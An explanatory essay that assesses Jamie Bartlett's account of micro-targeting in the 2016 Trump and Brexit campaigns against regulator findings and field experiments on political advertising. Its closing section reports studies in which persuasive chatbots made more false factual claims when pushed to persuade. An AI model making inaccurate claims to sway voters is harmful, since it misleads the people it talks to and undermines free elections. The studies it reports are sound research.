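# Jamie Bartlett on data-driven political campaigning, micro-targeting and free elections

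## How the Trump and Brexit campaigns used voter data, as Bartlett reported it

Jamie Bartlett is a British journalist and author who writes about the internet and its effect on politics. He spent about ten years at the London think tank Demos, where he ran the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media until 2017. That year he presented *The Secrets of Silicon Valley*, a two-part BBC series, and he used some of his reporting for it in his 2018 book, *The People Vs Tech*. In the book he argues that digital technology is weakening six pillars of democracy. One of them is free elections, which he covers in the third chapter, *Software Wars*.

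The chapter takes its title from Bartlett's distinction between an election's hardware and its software. The hardware is the technical side, such as accurate counts, polling stations and a way to register as a candidate. The software is voters' ability to make up their minds freely and with a clear head, using accurate information and a sound idea of their own interests. An election with perfect hardware can still fail to be free and fair if somebody tampers with the software in ways that voters barely notice. Bartlett thinks that campaigns run on personal data, algorithms and platform advertising are moving towards this kind of tampering. He cares less about who wins than about whether the election keeps its integrity.

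Bartlett conflates micro-targeting with personalisation. Micro-targeting means using data about voters to choose which small group sees which political message. Personalisation means fitting the content of a message to one person's traits or views. A campaign can do a lot of micro-targeting with very little personalisation, and on Bartlett's own evidence that is roughly what happened in 2016.

### Project Alamo

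Project Alamo was the Trump campaign's digital operation in San Antonio, Texas. Brad Parscale, a local web entrepreneur who had built websites for Trump's property business, ran it. One Sunday in May 2016 he asked Theresa Hong, a communications specialist he knew, to write the campaign's digital plan by Monday evening or Tuesday. The team soon grew from four people in a room to several dozen on a whole floor. The Republican Party moved in its own staff, and Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm, sent thirteen people. The hedge-fund billionaire Robert Mercer had invested in Cambridge Analytica because he felt that Republicans had fallen behind Democrats in digital campaigning. The firm had already worked for Ted Cruz, one of Trump's rivals for the nomination.

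The work began by combining databases from Cambridge Analytica and the Republican National Committee. Cambridge Analytica claimed that its database held about 5,000 data points on each of some 230 million Americans, covering purchases, income, car ownership, browsing history, voting records, and answers to telephone and Facebook surveys. The Committee contributed Voter Vault, its own enormous voter file.

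Cambridge Analytica's analysts divided the pooled data into dozens of "universes", the campaign's word for target groups, such as gun-owning men in the Midwest or Hispanic voters worried about national security. They then modelled how persuadable the members were, meaning how likely they were to change their vote, or to turn out at all, if the campaign contacted them. One of Bartlett's examples shows why it helped to join the files. The analysts had noticed that people who liked American-made cars tended to support Trump. A consumer file might show that a man has just bought a Ford, and the party's file that he has not voted for years. Neither fact is much use alone, but together they suggest a likely Trump supporter who needs a push to vote, so he goes near the top of the list.

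The Trump campaign also used the scores to decide where to campaign. A US presidential candidate needs 270 votes in the electoral college, and nearly every state gives all its votes to whoever comes first there. Alamo's analysts counted 13.5 million persuadable voters in sixteen battleground states and modelled which combinations of them would add up to a win. A computerised dashboard then recommended where to hold rallies, which doors to knock on, and where to aim emails, letters and television adverts.

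Hong showed Bartlett an advert made for working mothers concerned about childcare, one of the "universes" of voters that Cambridge Analytica had defined. Matt Oczkowski, the firm's chief product officer, would tell Hong what each universe cared about, and she made something to suit it. The mothers' advert used a soft voice and showed a happy but worried family, with the message that Trump was worried too. Trump himself did not appear. "This is warm and fuzzy," Hong said, explaining that this audience called for a softer approach. She featured Trump prominently in adverts for other universes. The advert was tailored to the group rather than to any one mother's character, and the firm used data to determine who belonged to the group.

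The Trump campaign used people's clicks to choose between adverts. It ran A/B tests, showing different versions of a message to comparable groups and keeping the one that performed best. Gary Coby, who handled advertising for the Republicans, sent out multiple versions of fundraising emails and thousands of versions of Facebook adverts. The team compared red, green and yellow buttons on donation pages, as well as unflattering photographs of Hillary Clinton. Bartlett puts the Facebook spending at about $70 million, on up to a hundred adverts a day.

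Facebook and Google also lent staff to the campaign. Bartlett quotes Parscale telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he had asked both companies for embedded employees and had insisted on Republicans. Hong showed Bartlett where these employees had sat and said Facebook gave the campaign "the white glove treatment". She also told him that she had written many of Trump's Facebook posts, which surprised him because he had read a lot of them and thought Trump wrote them.

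A few months before the vote, Parscale concluded from the models that Michigan and Wisconsin had enough swing voters and non-voters to be winnable, though most pundits considered both states safe for Clinton. He moved money there from everywhere else, a decision that made his name. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and Parscale's boss, told Trump to start campaigning in Pennsylvania. Trump won all three states, each by less than one per cent of the vote, though that doesn't show how much the adverts contributed.

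Most of this account comes from people who had run the operation and were proud of it, and the rooms were already empty when Bartlett toured the building in the summer of 2017. Later reporting supports its outline. In September 2020 Channel 4 News, a British television programme, obtained the campaign's database. In *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting*, Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues described nearly five terabytes of files on almost 200 million voters, an algorithm that sorted millions of people in sixteen battleground states into eight audiences, and a Facebook employee embedded with the campaign. They also reported almost six million different versions of adverts. They put Facebook spending at £44 million, or between $55 million and $60 million at the exchange rates of the campaign months, which is lower than Bartlett's figure.

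### Vote Leave and the other parties

Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, had won the June 2016 referendum a few months earlier with what Bartlett calls "a very similar approach". His account relies mainly on long essays by the campaign's director, Dominic Cummings. In *How the Brexit referendum was won*, Cummings explained that he had ignored pleas for posters and a big advertising agency, hired physicists, and put about 98% of the marketing money into digital. He held most of that money back until the very end, because he believed adverts work best close to the moment of decision, and then spent it on the adverts that had done best in experiments. In the same essay, Cummings mentions about 125 million leaflets and some 12,000 active volunteers, so the 98% cannot describe the campaign's whole effort.

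Vote Leave's testing resembled Alamo's, but it started with far less data. Alamo inherited two huge databases, while Vote Leave, by Cummings's account, could not afford even the standard commercial datasets. It had no legal route to the electoral register until early 2016, and then it waited a couple of months while local authorities sent their portions, often late and incomplete. So it needed people to volunteer information about themselves.

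Vote Leave collected voter data through a football contest that Bartlett thought "especially smart". It offered people the chance to win £50 million if they could guess the results of all 51 matches in the Euro 2016 tournament. To enter, they gave a phone number, an email address, a home address, and a score from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to vote to stay in the EU. The score gave the modellers each entrant's stated opinion on the referendum question, which a shopping record cannot provide, linked to a name and contact details.

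Vote Leave paid AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm, £2.7 million to place its adverts. Bartlett repeats Cummings's estimate that the campaign served around a billion targeted adverts, mostly through Facebook. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later got firmer figures from Facebook. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), Vote Leave ran 1,034 adverts on Facebook between 19 April and 20 June 2016, and AggregateIQ paid about £1.5 million for them. The billion must therefore be the number of times adverts were shown, with the same designs repeated across millions of screens.

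The regulator also found that AggregateIQ used personal data from Vote Leave to create lookalike audiences on Facebook, which are groups of new people who resemble a list of known supporters. The ICO (2020) described this as standard Facebook functionality in the letter to Parliament that closed its investigation. It added that AggregateIQ had sorted voters by how persuadable they were, which is close to what Cambridge Analytica did in Texas.

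Cummings had boasted of doing things with data "that have never been done before", but standard Facebook functionality does not match that claim. In *The Vote Leave campaign wasn’t as clever as it thinks it was*, Carrington (2016) tried the voter database that Cummings released after the referendum and was unimpressed. The database was canvassing software, though, so trying it cannot establish how good the physicists' models were.

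Bartlett wants to make clear that the left has used voter data in similar ways. In 2008 Barack Obama's analysts scored every voter in the country on how likely they were to vote and whether they supported him. In 2017 the Labour Party used an in-house tool called Promote, which combined Facebook information with the party's voter data so that senior activists could send local messages to persuadable people. Bartlett remarks with some irritation that liberals were comfortable with all this while their own side was doing it.

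On the spread of the practice he was plainly right. When investigators questioned the British parties for the ICO's *Democracy disrupted?* (2018), they found that the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats all kept central voter databases and matched them with data from canvassing, surveys and commercial suppliers. All three had used software that guesses a person's ethnicity and age from their name. (The report's general remarks about elections becoming "datified" are weaker support, because the ICO took them from a study it had commissioned from Bartlett's old centre at Demos.)

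### What investigators found about Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, weeks before the book came out, Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, told the *Observer* newspaper that the firm had improperly obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Much of the alarm was about psychographics, the practice of inferring people's personality traits from data and designing messages to suit them.

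The ICO worked out how the Facebook data was collected. Researchers at Cambridge University had used an online quiz to show that they could predict a person's traits, ethnicity and politics from as few as 68 Facebook "likes". Cambridge Analytica asked one of them, David Stillwell, for his data, but he refused. Aleksandr Kogan, another academic with Cambridge links, offered to collect the data himself through an app called *thisisyourdigitallife*. A survey company paid people less than a dollar each to use it, and about 320,000 took a personality test while logged in to Facebook. The app took their profile data and, by default, data about their friends, who had never seen the test. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people.

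The friends had not answered any questions, so Kogan's company estimated their personalities from the pages they had liked. Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, matched the results against its American voter records by name, date of birth and location. This produced entries for about 30 million people, each with a voter ID, an address, a turnout record, a likely party and a predicted personality.

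None of this was lawful under British data-protection law. The ICO found that nobody had validly agreed to it, and would have fined the firm heavily had it not already collapsed. Facebook was fined £500,000, the maximum then available. In *The Cambridge Analytica row shows politics moving in a disturbing direction*, an article from the week the firm suspended its chief executive, Alexander Nix, Bartlett wrote that "nearly, if not all" of its data was legally acquired. "Nearly all" may be true by volume, since the firm bought most of its data from commercial suppliers, but the ICO's finding rules out "all".

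The ICO thought the firm's well-known figure of 5,000 data points per person may have been an exaggeration, and its inventory of the firm's files from September 2015 supports this. One consumer file held about 3,000 data points each on 100 million people. Others held around 500, or 50, on 160 million. For 30 million people, there were also 570 data points each from Facebook likes and ten from personality inventories. Someone who appeared in all these files would have had a little over 4,100, and most people would have had far fewer. The list is incomplete, but by another estimate the firm had bought more than 130 billion data points, or fewer than 600 for each of 230 million adults.

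After going through 700 terabytes of seized material, the ICO reported that SCL had mostly downloaded free, widely used software libraries, tried various ready-made types of model, and kept whichever predicted best. These are standard data science methods, and the investigators found no secret ones. The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees doubted the models and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

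Nix told Bartlett that Cambridge Analytica had not used psychographics for Trump, and Parscale told *60 Minutes* the same. Nobody disputes that the firm tried the technique for Cruz. In 2018 the regulator, the ICO, wrote that the firm had used some of the Facebook data to target voters during the 2016 presidential campaign process. By 2020 the ICO said only that it suspected this, and that it could not tell which of Kogan's data had been used in which part of any campaign. But it had also recovered evidence suggesting that the firm used similar models, based on predicted personality traits, with Republican National Committee data. Since that data was half of what went into Alamo, the denials look less credible now than when Bartlett heard them, though they have not been disproved.

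The ICO found no involvement by Cambridge Analytica in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries about data from UKIP, the anti-EU party. An annex to the letter also mentions limited work on UKIP membership data for Leave.EU, a rival to Vote Leave. The data Kogan passed to Cambridge Analytica could not have been used in the referendum because it concerned American voters.

AggregateIQ's relationship with SCL was disputed. It had built campaign software for SCL and placed adverts for it in the United States. SCL had paid some of AggregateIQ's Facebook bills directly, and one piece of evidence described the company as SCL's Canadian branch. AggregateIQ always said it was only a contractor, and in 2018 the ICO had accepted that the relationship was contractual.

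Several pro-Brexit figures took the closing letter as clearing the Leave campaigns of wrongdoing. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was a limited reply to a parliamentary committee, and that informed critics had never alleged the link it supposedly disproved. The objection is fair, since the same letter records fines of £40,000 for Vote Leave and £15,000 for Leave.EU. Bartlett's chapter is unaffected on this point, because he had linked Vote Leave to AggregateIQ and to a style of campaigning, but never to Cambridge Analytica.

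### Why Bartlett called psychographics a distraction

Bartlett admits he was "mildly obsessed" with whether Alamo used psychographics, but he came to think this was the wrong thing to obsess over. He argued in his article that people were blaming Nix, a silver-tongued villain, when they should have been worried that nearly all of the firm's digital methods were "perfectly legal and widespread". Without the personality scores, every party could still use the universes, the persuadability models and the constant testing.

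The investigations mostly support Bartlett. The methods were ordinary, and the other parties had them too. "Perfectly legal" is a bit generous, at least for Britain, where the ICO wrote to eleven parties about problems they had to fix, including failing to tell voters how they used personal data. But this also supports Bartlett, because the regulator had found fault with normal practice that didn't involve Nix.

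One of the eight audiences in the database that Channel 4 News obtained was labelled "Deterrence", and it did not depend on psychographics either. Trump's chief data scientist later publicly described it as people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote". Rabkin and colleagues found 3.5 million Black Americans in it. Black people made up 5.4% of Wisconsin's population but 17% of its Deterrence group, and 32% of Georgia's population but 61% of its Deterrence group.

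Accounts conflict on what the campaign did with the label. Parscale had said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that the campaign ran nothing aimed at African Americans. Trump's re-election campaign called the segment "fake news", and an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the material went unused, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020). But Rabkin and colleagues saw a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica recorded that the campaign had aimed a video at African Americans and spent $55,000 on it in Georgia alone. The video showed Clinton referring to Black youths as "super predators".

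There is decent evidence for the label and for at least one negative advert aimed at Black voters, but nobody has publicly connected the two. Outsiders cannot check, because many of the adverts were dark posts, visible only to the people they were aimed at, and Facebook had no public archive of political adverts in 2016. Bartlett mentions neither the label nor any such advert in his chapter. Every universe he describes is a group of people the campaign hoped to win over, perhaps because his guides to the operation had made the adverts meant to persuade them.

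In the book, though, he gave another reason for calling psychographics a distraction, and it has held up less well. He wrote in *Software Wars* that the bigger picture was the way that companies like Cambridge Analytica "understand our inner thoughts". The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had patchy data and borrowed software, and that its own staff doubted its predictions. The firm could make a fair guess at who might vote Republican and who had stopped voting, which is useful to a campaign but falls far short of understanding voters' inner thoughts.

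## Whether targeted adverts change votes

Bartlett dismisses the idea that Parscale, Hong or Vladimir Putin duped voters into backing Trump. In *Software Wars* he attributes the result to many factors, including economic stagnation, a dreary opponent and a revolt by the white working class. He also points out that the data firms were happy to spread the duping story because it was good for business. But he writes that Project Alamo "probably was decisive" in a relatively close race between two unpopular candidates.

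He had sounded less sure a few weeks before the book came out. In *The Spectator*, a British magazine, Bartlett asked "does any of this stuff even work?" and suggested that people credit data science with a dark power because so few of them understand it. He still thought the techniques made a difference in tight elections, but said only that "you can argue" Cambridge Analytica swung the election for Trump. His case rests on how few votes Trump needed, and he cites no measurement in either piece of how many votes the adverts moved.

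### The arithmetic of a close election

Trump won Pennsylvania by about 44,000 votes out of six million, Wisconsin by 22,000 and Michigan by 11,000. A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so each switch changes the margin by two. Just over 22,000 switches would have reversed Pennsylvania. Suppose that the campaign's adverts reached three million people there. They would then have had to change the votes of about 0.7% of those people, or one in 136. (Getting a non-voter to the polls adds only one vote, so a campaign that worked purely on turnout would have needed about 1.5%.)

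To decide the election, Alamo had to do a little more than Bartlett implies. Trump won states worth 306 electoral votes and needed 270, so he could have lost any two of the three states and still become president. Alamo was decisive only if it supplied the margin in all three, though that would still have taken fewer than 40,000 switched votes in total.

Bartlett is right that an effect far too small for anyone to notice among their friends can decide a presidential election. But it doesn't follow that the adverts had an effect of this size, or that any such effect came from targeting rather than the volume of advertising. Clinton was advertising too, with a targeting system that Bartlett calls extremely sophisticated, so only the difference between the two campaigns' effects could have moved the margin.

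Calling something "decisive" is also a weak claim in a race this close, because many things were decisive in the same sense. Ball (2018), reviewing the book for the website UnHerd, called the claim arguable "but perhaps a stretch". He listed traditional media and the WikiLeaks disclosures among the other causes, and noted that Cambridge Analytica's earlier work for Ted Cruz had been wildly ineffective.

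### What the trials found

Campaigns advertise most to people they expect to respond, so comparing voters who saw adverts with voters who didn't is misleading. The better method is a field experiment, in which a randomly chosen group of voters gets the campaign's messages and the rest don't.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such studies of American campaigns and added nine of their own. When a campaign contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. Bartlett's 0.7% in Pennsylvania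 would have required persuading one in 136, which is slightly more than even the optimistic figure for the average effect.

The average is weak evidence about online adverts, though. Most of the trials tested letters, phone calls or doorstep visits, and one large mail trial accounts for most of its precision. Only two tested online adverts close to election day. They found effects of zero and 1.1 points, with margins of error of about 4 and 6 points, which are far too wide to detect an effect of 0.7 points.

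Kalla and Broockman explain the small effects by arguing that most voters choose by party label and, by the autumn, have already heard whatever a campaign could tell them. Contact many months earlier often seemed to persuade voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had faded in the two studies that checked again later.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of far more advertising than the tiny amounts, such as one leaflet, that field experiments are often criticised for testing. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on online adverts against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted voters who followed politics little and whose views on Trump it estimated, using models, to be in the middle. It kept a random group of similar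 voters out of the programme. The people it matched to an online account saw an average of 754 adverts each.

Overall turnout barely changed, with an estimated effect of −0.06 percentage points and a range from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by about 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall among Trump leaners is the closest these trials come to testing what the Trump campaign's "Deterrence" label implied, but on its own it is too small to distinguish from zero.

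Even if everyone the adverts brought out to vote chose Biden, and everyone they kept at home would have chosen Trump, Acronym would have gained only 0.3 or 0.4 net votes per hundred people it targeted. Since it matched only about 60% of them, that might mean 0.5 to 0.7 per hundred people who saw the adverts. Reversing the result in Pennsylvania took about 1.5 per hundred. Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on how people voted, so these estimates leave out any votes gained by changing people's minds.

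Bartlett also includes "trolls and bots" among the causes of Trump's win. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook adverts decided the election through turnout.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes the newest trial, which is also the closest to Bartlett's question. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran it during the 2020 election with Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. About 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users took part. For a random share of them, Meta replaced every political advert with an ordinary one for the six weeks before election day. Facebook users whose feeds were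 unchanged saw an average of 132 political adverts in that time.

The researchers detected no effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of Trump or votes. People who kept their adverts gave their own party's candidate an estimated 2 extra net votes per hundred people, with a range from −0.2 to 4.2. Because a switched vote counts double in the net figure, this is equivalent to 1% of people switching, with a range from slightly below zero to 2.1%. Bartlett's 0.7% is well inside that range, which also includes zero, so the trial was not precise enough to distinguish his figure from no effect.

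The cost figures don't rule out Bartlett's view either. Allcott and colleagues calculated that $1,000 of extra advertising gained at most 30 net votes, and they cite an earlier estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television. At that lower rate, Trump's combined margin of 77,000 votes in the three states would have cost about $13 million, far below either estimate of his Facebook spending.

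There are two reasons to doubt that the spending worked like this. People mostly saw adverts from their own party, so if the adverts worked, they strengthened support on both sides and much of the effect would have cancelled out. And most adverts weren't meant to change anybody's mind. In 2020, 46% of the presidential adverts that Facebook users saw were appeals for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade, while undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had already chosen. If Alamo's adverts were a similar mixture, a good part of its $70 million went on raising money.

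### Evidence that online campaigning works

*Politics in the Facebook Era* (Liberini and colleagues, 2018) has the advantage of studying the 2016 election itself, and its conclusion is much closer to Bartlett's. The researchers collected the daily prices Facebook charged for reaching different kinds of users, treated a high price as a sign that the campaigns were trying to reach that group, and matched the prices to a national survey of voters. They concluded that targeted campaigning on Facebook had persuaded undecided voters to support Trump and Republican supporters to turn out.

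This is real evidence, but it is weaker than a randomised trial. The price of advertising to a group rises when any advertiser, political or commercial, wants to reach it. The campaigns also did not choose their target groups at random, and they may have chosen groups that were already moving towards Trump.

Other trials of online adverts have produced mixed results. Coppock, Green and Porter randomly assigned Democratic adverts to postal districts in Florida in 2018 and found very small effects (*Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, 2022). Allcott and colleagues converted the results of several earlier trials to a common scale. By their main estimate, a thousand showings of an advert in the 2020 race produced about 0.35 net votes. The equivalent figures were 0.9 for a 2016 campaign in Berlin and 23 for Mexican adverts about the record of local governments, but neither is precise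 enough to exclude zero. Still, adverts could plausibly have more effect in a Mexican municipal election, where they may tell people something new, than in a contest over Donald Trump.

The most striking recent result concerns social media creators, whom voters choose to follow. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45, recruited before the 2024 election. The researchers paid some participants, through fortnightly quizzes, to keep up with five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Those whose creators mostly covered politics became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The effect was clearest compared with a group who followed non-political creators and drifted to the right.

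These effects are larger than those adverts usually have, and they came from months of watching people the participants had grown to trust. Bartlett had noticed something similar in Britain. He wrote that Labour's supporters in 2017 reached more people, and were more believable, because they made and shared their own material. Later evidence supports that part of his chapter better than the part about Alamo's adverts.

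Vote Leave is a separate case because it fought a referendum. In American ballot measures, where no party labels appear beside the options, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points (range 1.4 to 5.0). Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so the result would have been reversed if some 635,000 Leave voters, or 1.9% of everyone who voted, had switched to Remain. An effect of 3.2 points on enough people would have been sufficient to decide the result. But the ballot-measure trials tested letters, phone calls and doorstep visits, often on subjects such as redistricting that few voters think about, whereas the British had been arguing about Europe for decades. None of these trials tested Vote Leave's adverts, so they do not establish how large the campaign's effect was.

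### What targeting adds

A targeted advert can work even if the targeting adds nothing to its effect. To measure the effect of targeting itself, researchers have to compare a targeted campaign with a good untargeted one, and few have done so.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested messages about two American policy proposals, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. In the first phase, about 23,000 people saw one of several persuasive messages or none, then said how far they supported the policy. The researchers used a machine-learning model to work out from these answers which message did best with which kind of person. In the second phase, new participants saw the message the model selected for them, the single message that had done best overall, or one chosen at random.

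On average, the targeted messages moved opinion at least 70% more than the alternatives, including the best single message, but nearly all of that advantage came from one of the two policies. Targeting helped less in a second experiment, where the researchers used it to choose which issue to raise with each person.

Matching adverts to one trait, such as party or age, worked as well as matching them to several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn’t find much evidence that microtargeting works", referring to the kind that combines many traits. This suggests that a campaign could get the same benefit from a list of ages or party registrations as from Cambridge Analytica's 5,000 data points.

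A 70% gain can also be small in absolute terms. If an ordinary message persuades one voter in 800, a message that is 70% better persuades one in 470. These figures are only an illustration, because Tappin and colleagues measured opinions about policies just after people had seen a message, and opinions change more easily than votes.

Some researchers report larger gains. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, trained a model to choose among five anti-Biden adverts in a survey experiment during the 2020 campaign. The targeted adverts cut people's intention to vote for Biden by 7.1 points more than randomly chosen ones. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some of the five adverts were presumably poor, and a campaign can gain a lot just by showing everybody the best one.

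Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, go further and call the persuasive benefits "well-established". They mean adverts matched to personality, which is personalisation as much as micro-targeting. The psychologist Tom Stafford reanalysed data from one such experiment and wrote in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the differences between adverts were far larger than the gain from matching. If he is right, Alamo could have gained more from constantly testing its adverts than from targeting its universes.

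Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 of their own adverts, with over 500,000 respondents. Some adverts were noticeably more persuasive than others, and the usual theories were poor at predicting which. Testing can therefore help a campaign find the more persuasive ones, but it needs money to show them to enough people. This is decent support for Bartlett's worry that power would shift towards those with "good data and lots of money". However, Alamo chose many of its winning adverts by clicks and donations, and an advert that gets supporters to click may not change an opponent's mind.

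Targeting can also mean choosing whom to contact, whatever the message. The evidence for this kind of targeting is stronger. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments to see which groups of voters its conversations persuaded, and then concentrated on those groups. In one state, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in a summary of their work, this brought 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. That improvement is very large by the standards of this research, but it came from trained canvassers on doorsteps and depended on measuring persuasion directly. Alamo's persuadability scores were predictions from consumer and voting records, and Bartlett reports no comparable test of their accuracy.

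### Facebook's "I voted" message

Bartlett thought Facebook had revealed, almost by accident, why these tactics can be so effective. He writes that during the 2012 presidential election, millions of people posted that they had voted, and their friends became slightly more likely to vote too, which may have raised turnout by 340,000. He adds that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Similar posts shown only to likely Democrats there might have changed the result.

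The figure of 340,000 extra votes comes from the congressional elections of November 2010. Bond and colleagues published it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* in September 2012, before that year's presidential election. In a deliberate experiment, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of users' feeds, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. A small random group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another small group saw no reminder. According to public voting records, people who saw the pictures were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who saw no reminder. The reminder without pictures made no difference. Most of the 340,000 are estimated votes from the effect spreading to users' friends.

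So the experiment measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for. The message wasn't an advert, it favoured no party, and Facebook showed it to nearly everyone. Campaigns that pay for adverts to raise turnout have had less success. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reviews earlier studies, which found a few small or conditional gains but more often no effect.

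Bartlett's Florida example still holds after the correction. With an effect of 0.4 points, Facebook would have needed to show the message to only about 135,000 likely Democrats to produce 537 extra votes. He says there is no evidence that the company has ever done this. It would need no personality scores or persuasive advert, and the platform would have the power to do it, not a campaign like Alamo.

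## Whether machine-written personal messages persuade more

In *Software Wars* Bartlett also imagined a future in which each voter receives an advert that a machine has written for them alone, tuned to their personality and mood. This goes well beyond Project Alamo, where Hong made one advert for all worried working mothers. Bartlett described how it might work in *The Future of Political Campaigning* (Bartlett, Smith and Acton, 2018), a study that his old centre at Demos produced for the ICO that July. The study looked two to five years ahead.

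Software such as Facebook's Dynamic Creative could already assemble a campaign's own headlines, pictures and buttons into many versions of an advert and keep the combination that people responded to. Bartlett and his co-authors expected programs to write the messages too, using what a party knew about each voter, and to constantly test variants and revise them based on the results. Chatbots would reply to voters and bring up concerns they had mentioned before. To guess what frustrated someone, a party might combine their social media posts with their heating bills and fitness tracker data.

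Bartlett and his two colleagues declined to judge whether these techniques would work, and cited Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact changes very few votes. They knew of "very little evidence" that psychographics influences political choices. Their best evidence came from a study of product advertising, in which adverts matched to personality brought up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones, but they warned that the same approach may not win votes.

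### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Language models, programs that learn to write and converse from huge amounts of text, have since made personal messages easy to write. In early results, messages by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by only about 2% to 4%, according to a review, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024).

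Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters about real candidates, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the method. Before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

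Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. A shift on this scale does not necessarily change a vote, since somebody who goes from 10 to 14 is still a Trump voter. Chatbots moved opponents' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, who were asked about their own 2025 elections.

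*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. The trials of ordinary campaigning had also found more persuasion on ballot measures than in general elections. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

Lin and colleagues looked at 27 tactics the chatbots used. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals, calls to vote and attempts to head off objections did less. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. The chatbots' factual claims were not always true, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

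These chatbots also fitted their arguments to the preferences each person had stated, so the study can't show how much the tailoring contributed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such factors separately. They collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

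| What the researchers changed | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

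In the extra training, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need the most expensive system. The method closely resembles the A/B testing in the Demos forecast, but it selects for changes of opinion rather than clicks.

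Telling chatbots to use facts made them more persuasive by getting them to make more checkable claims. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The instruction also made some models less truthful, and the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that the number of claims mattered more than their falsehood.

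### Chatbots against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled earlier experiments, found too little evidence to say whether models or humans persuade better. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that two Anthropic models were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign adverts.

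Newer models have persuaded people more than campaign adverts did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of these models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, a chatbot raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The videos lasted under a minute, while people typically exchanged seven rounds of messages with a chatbot, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

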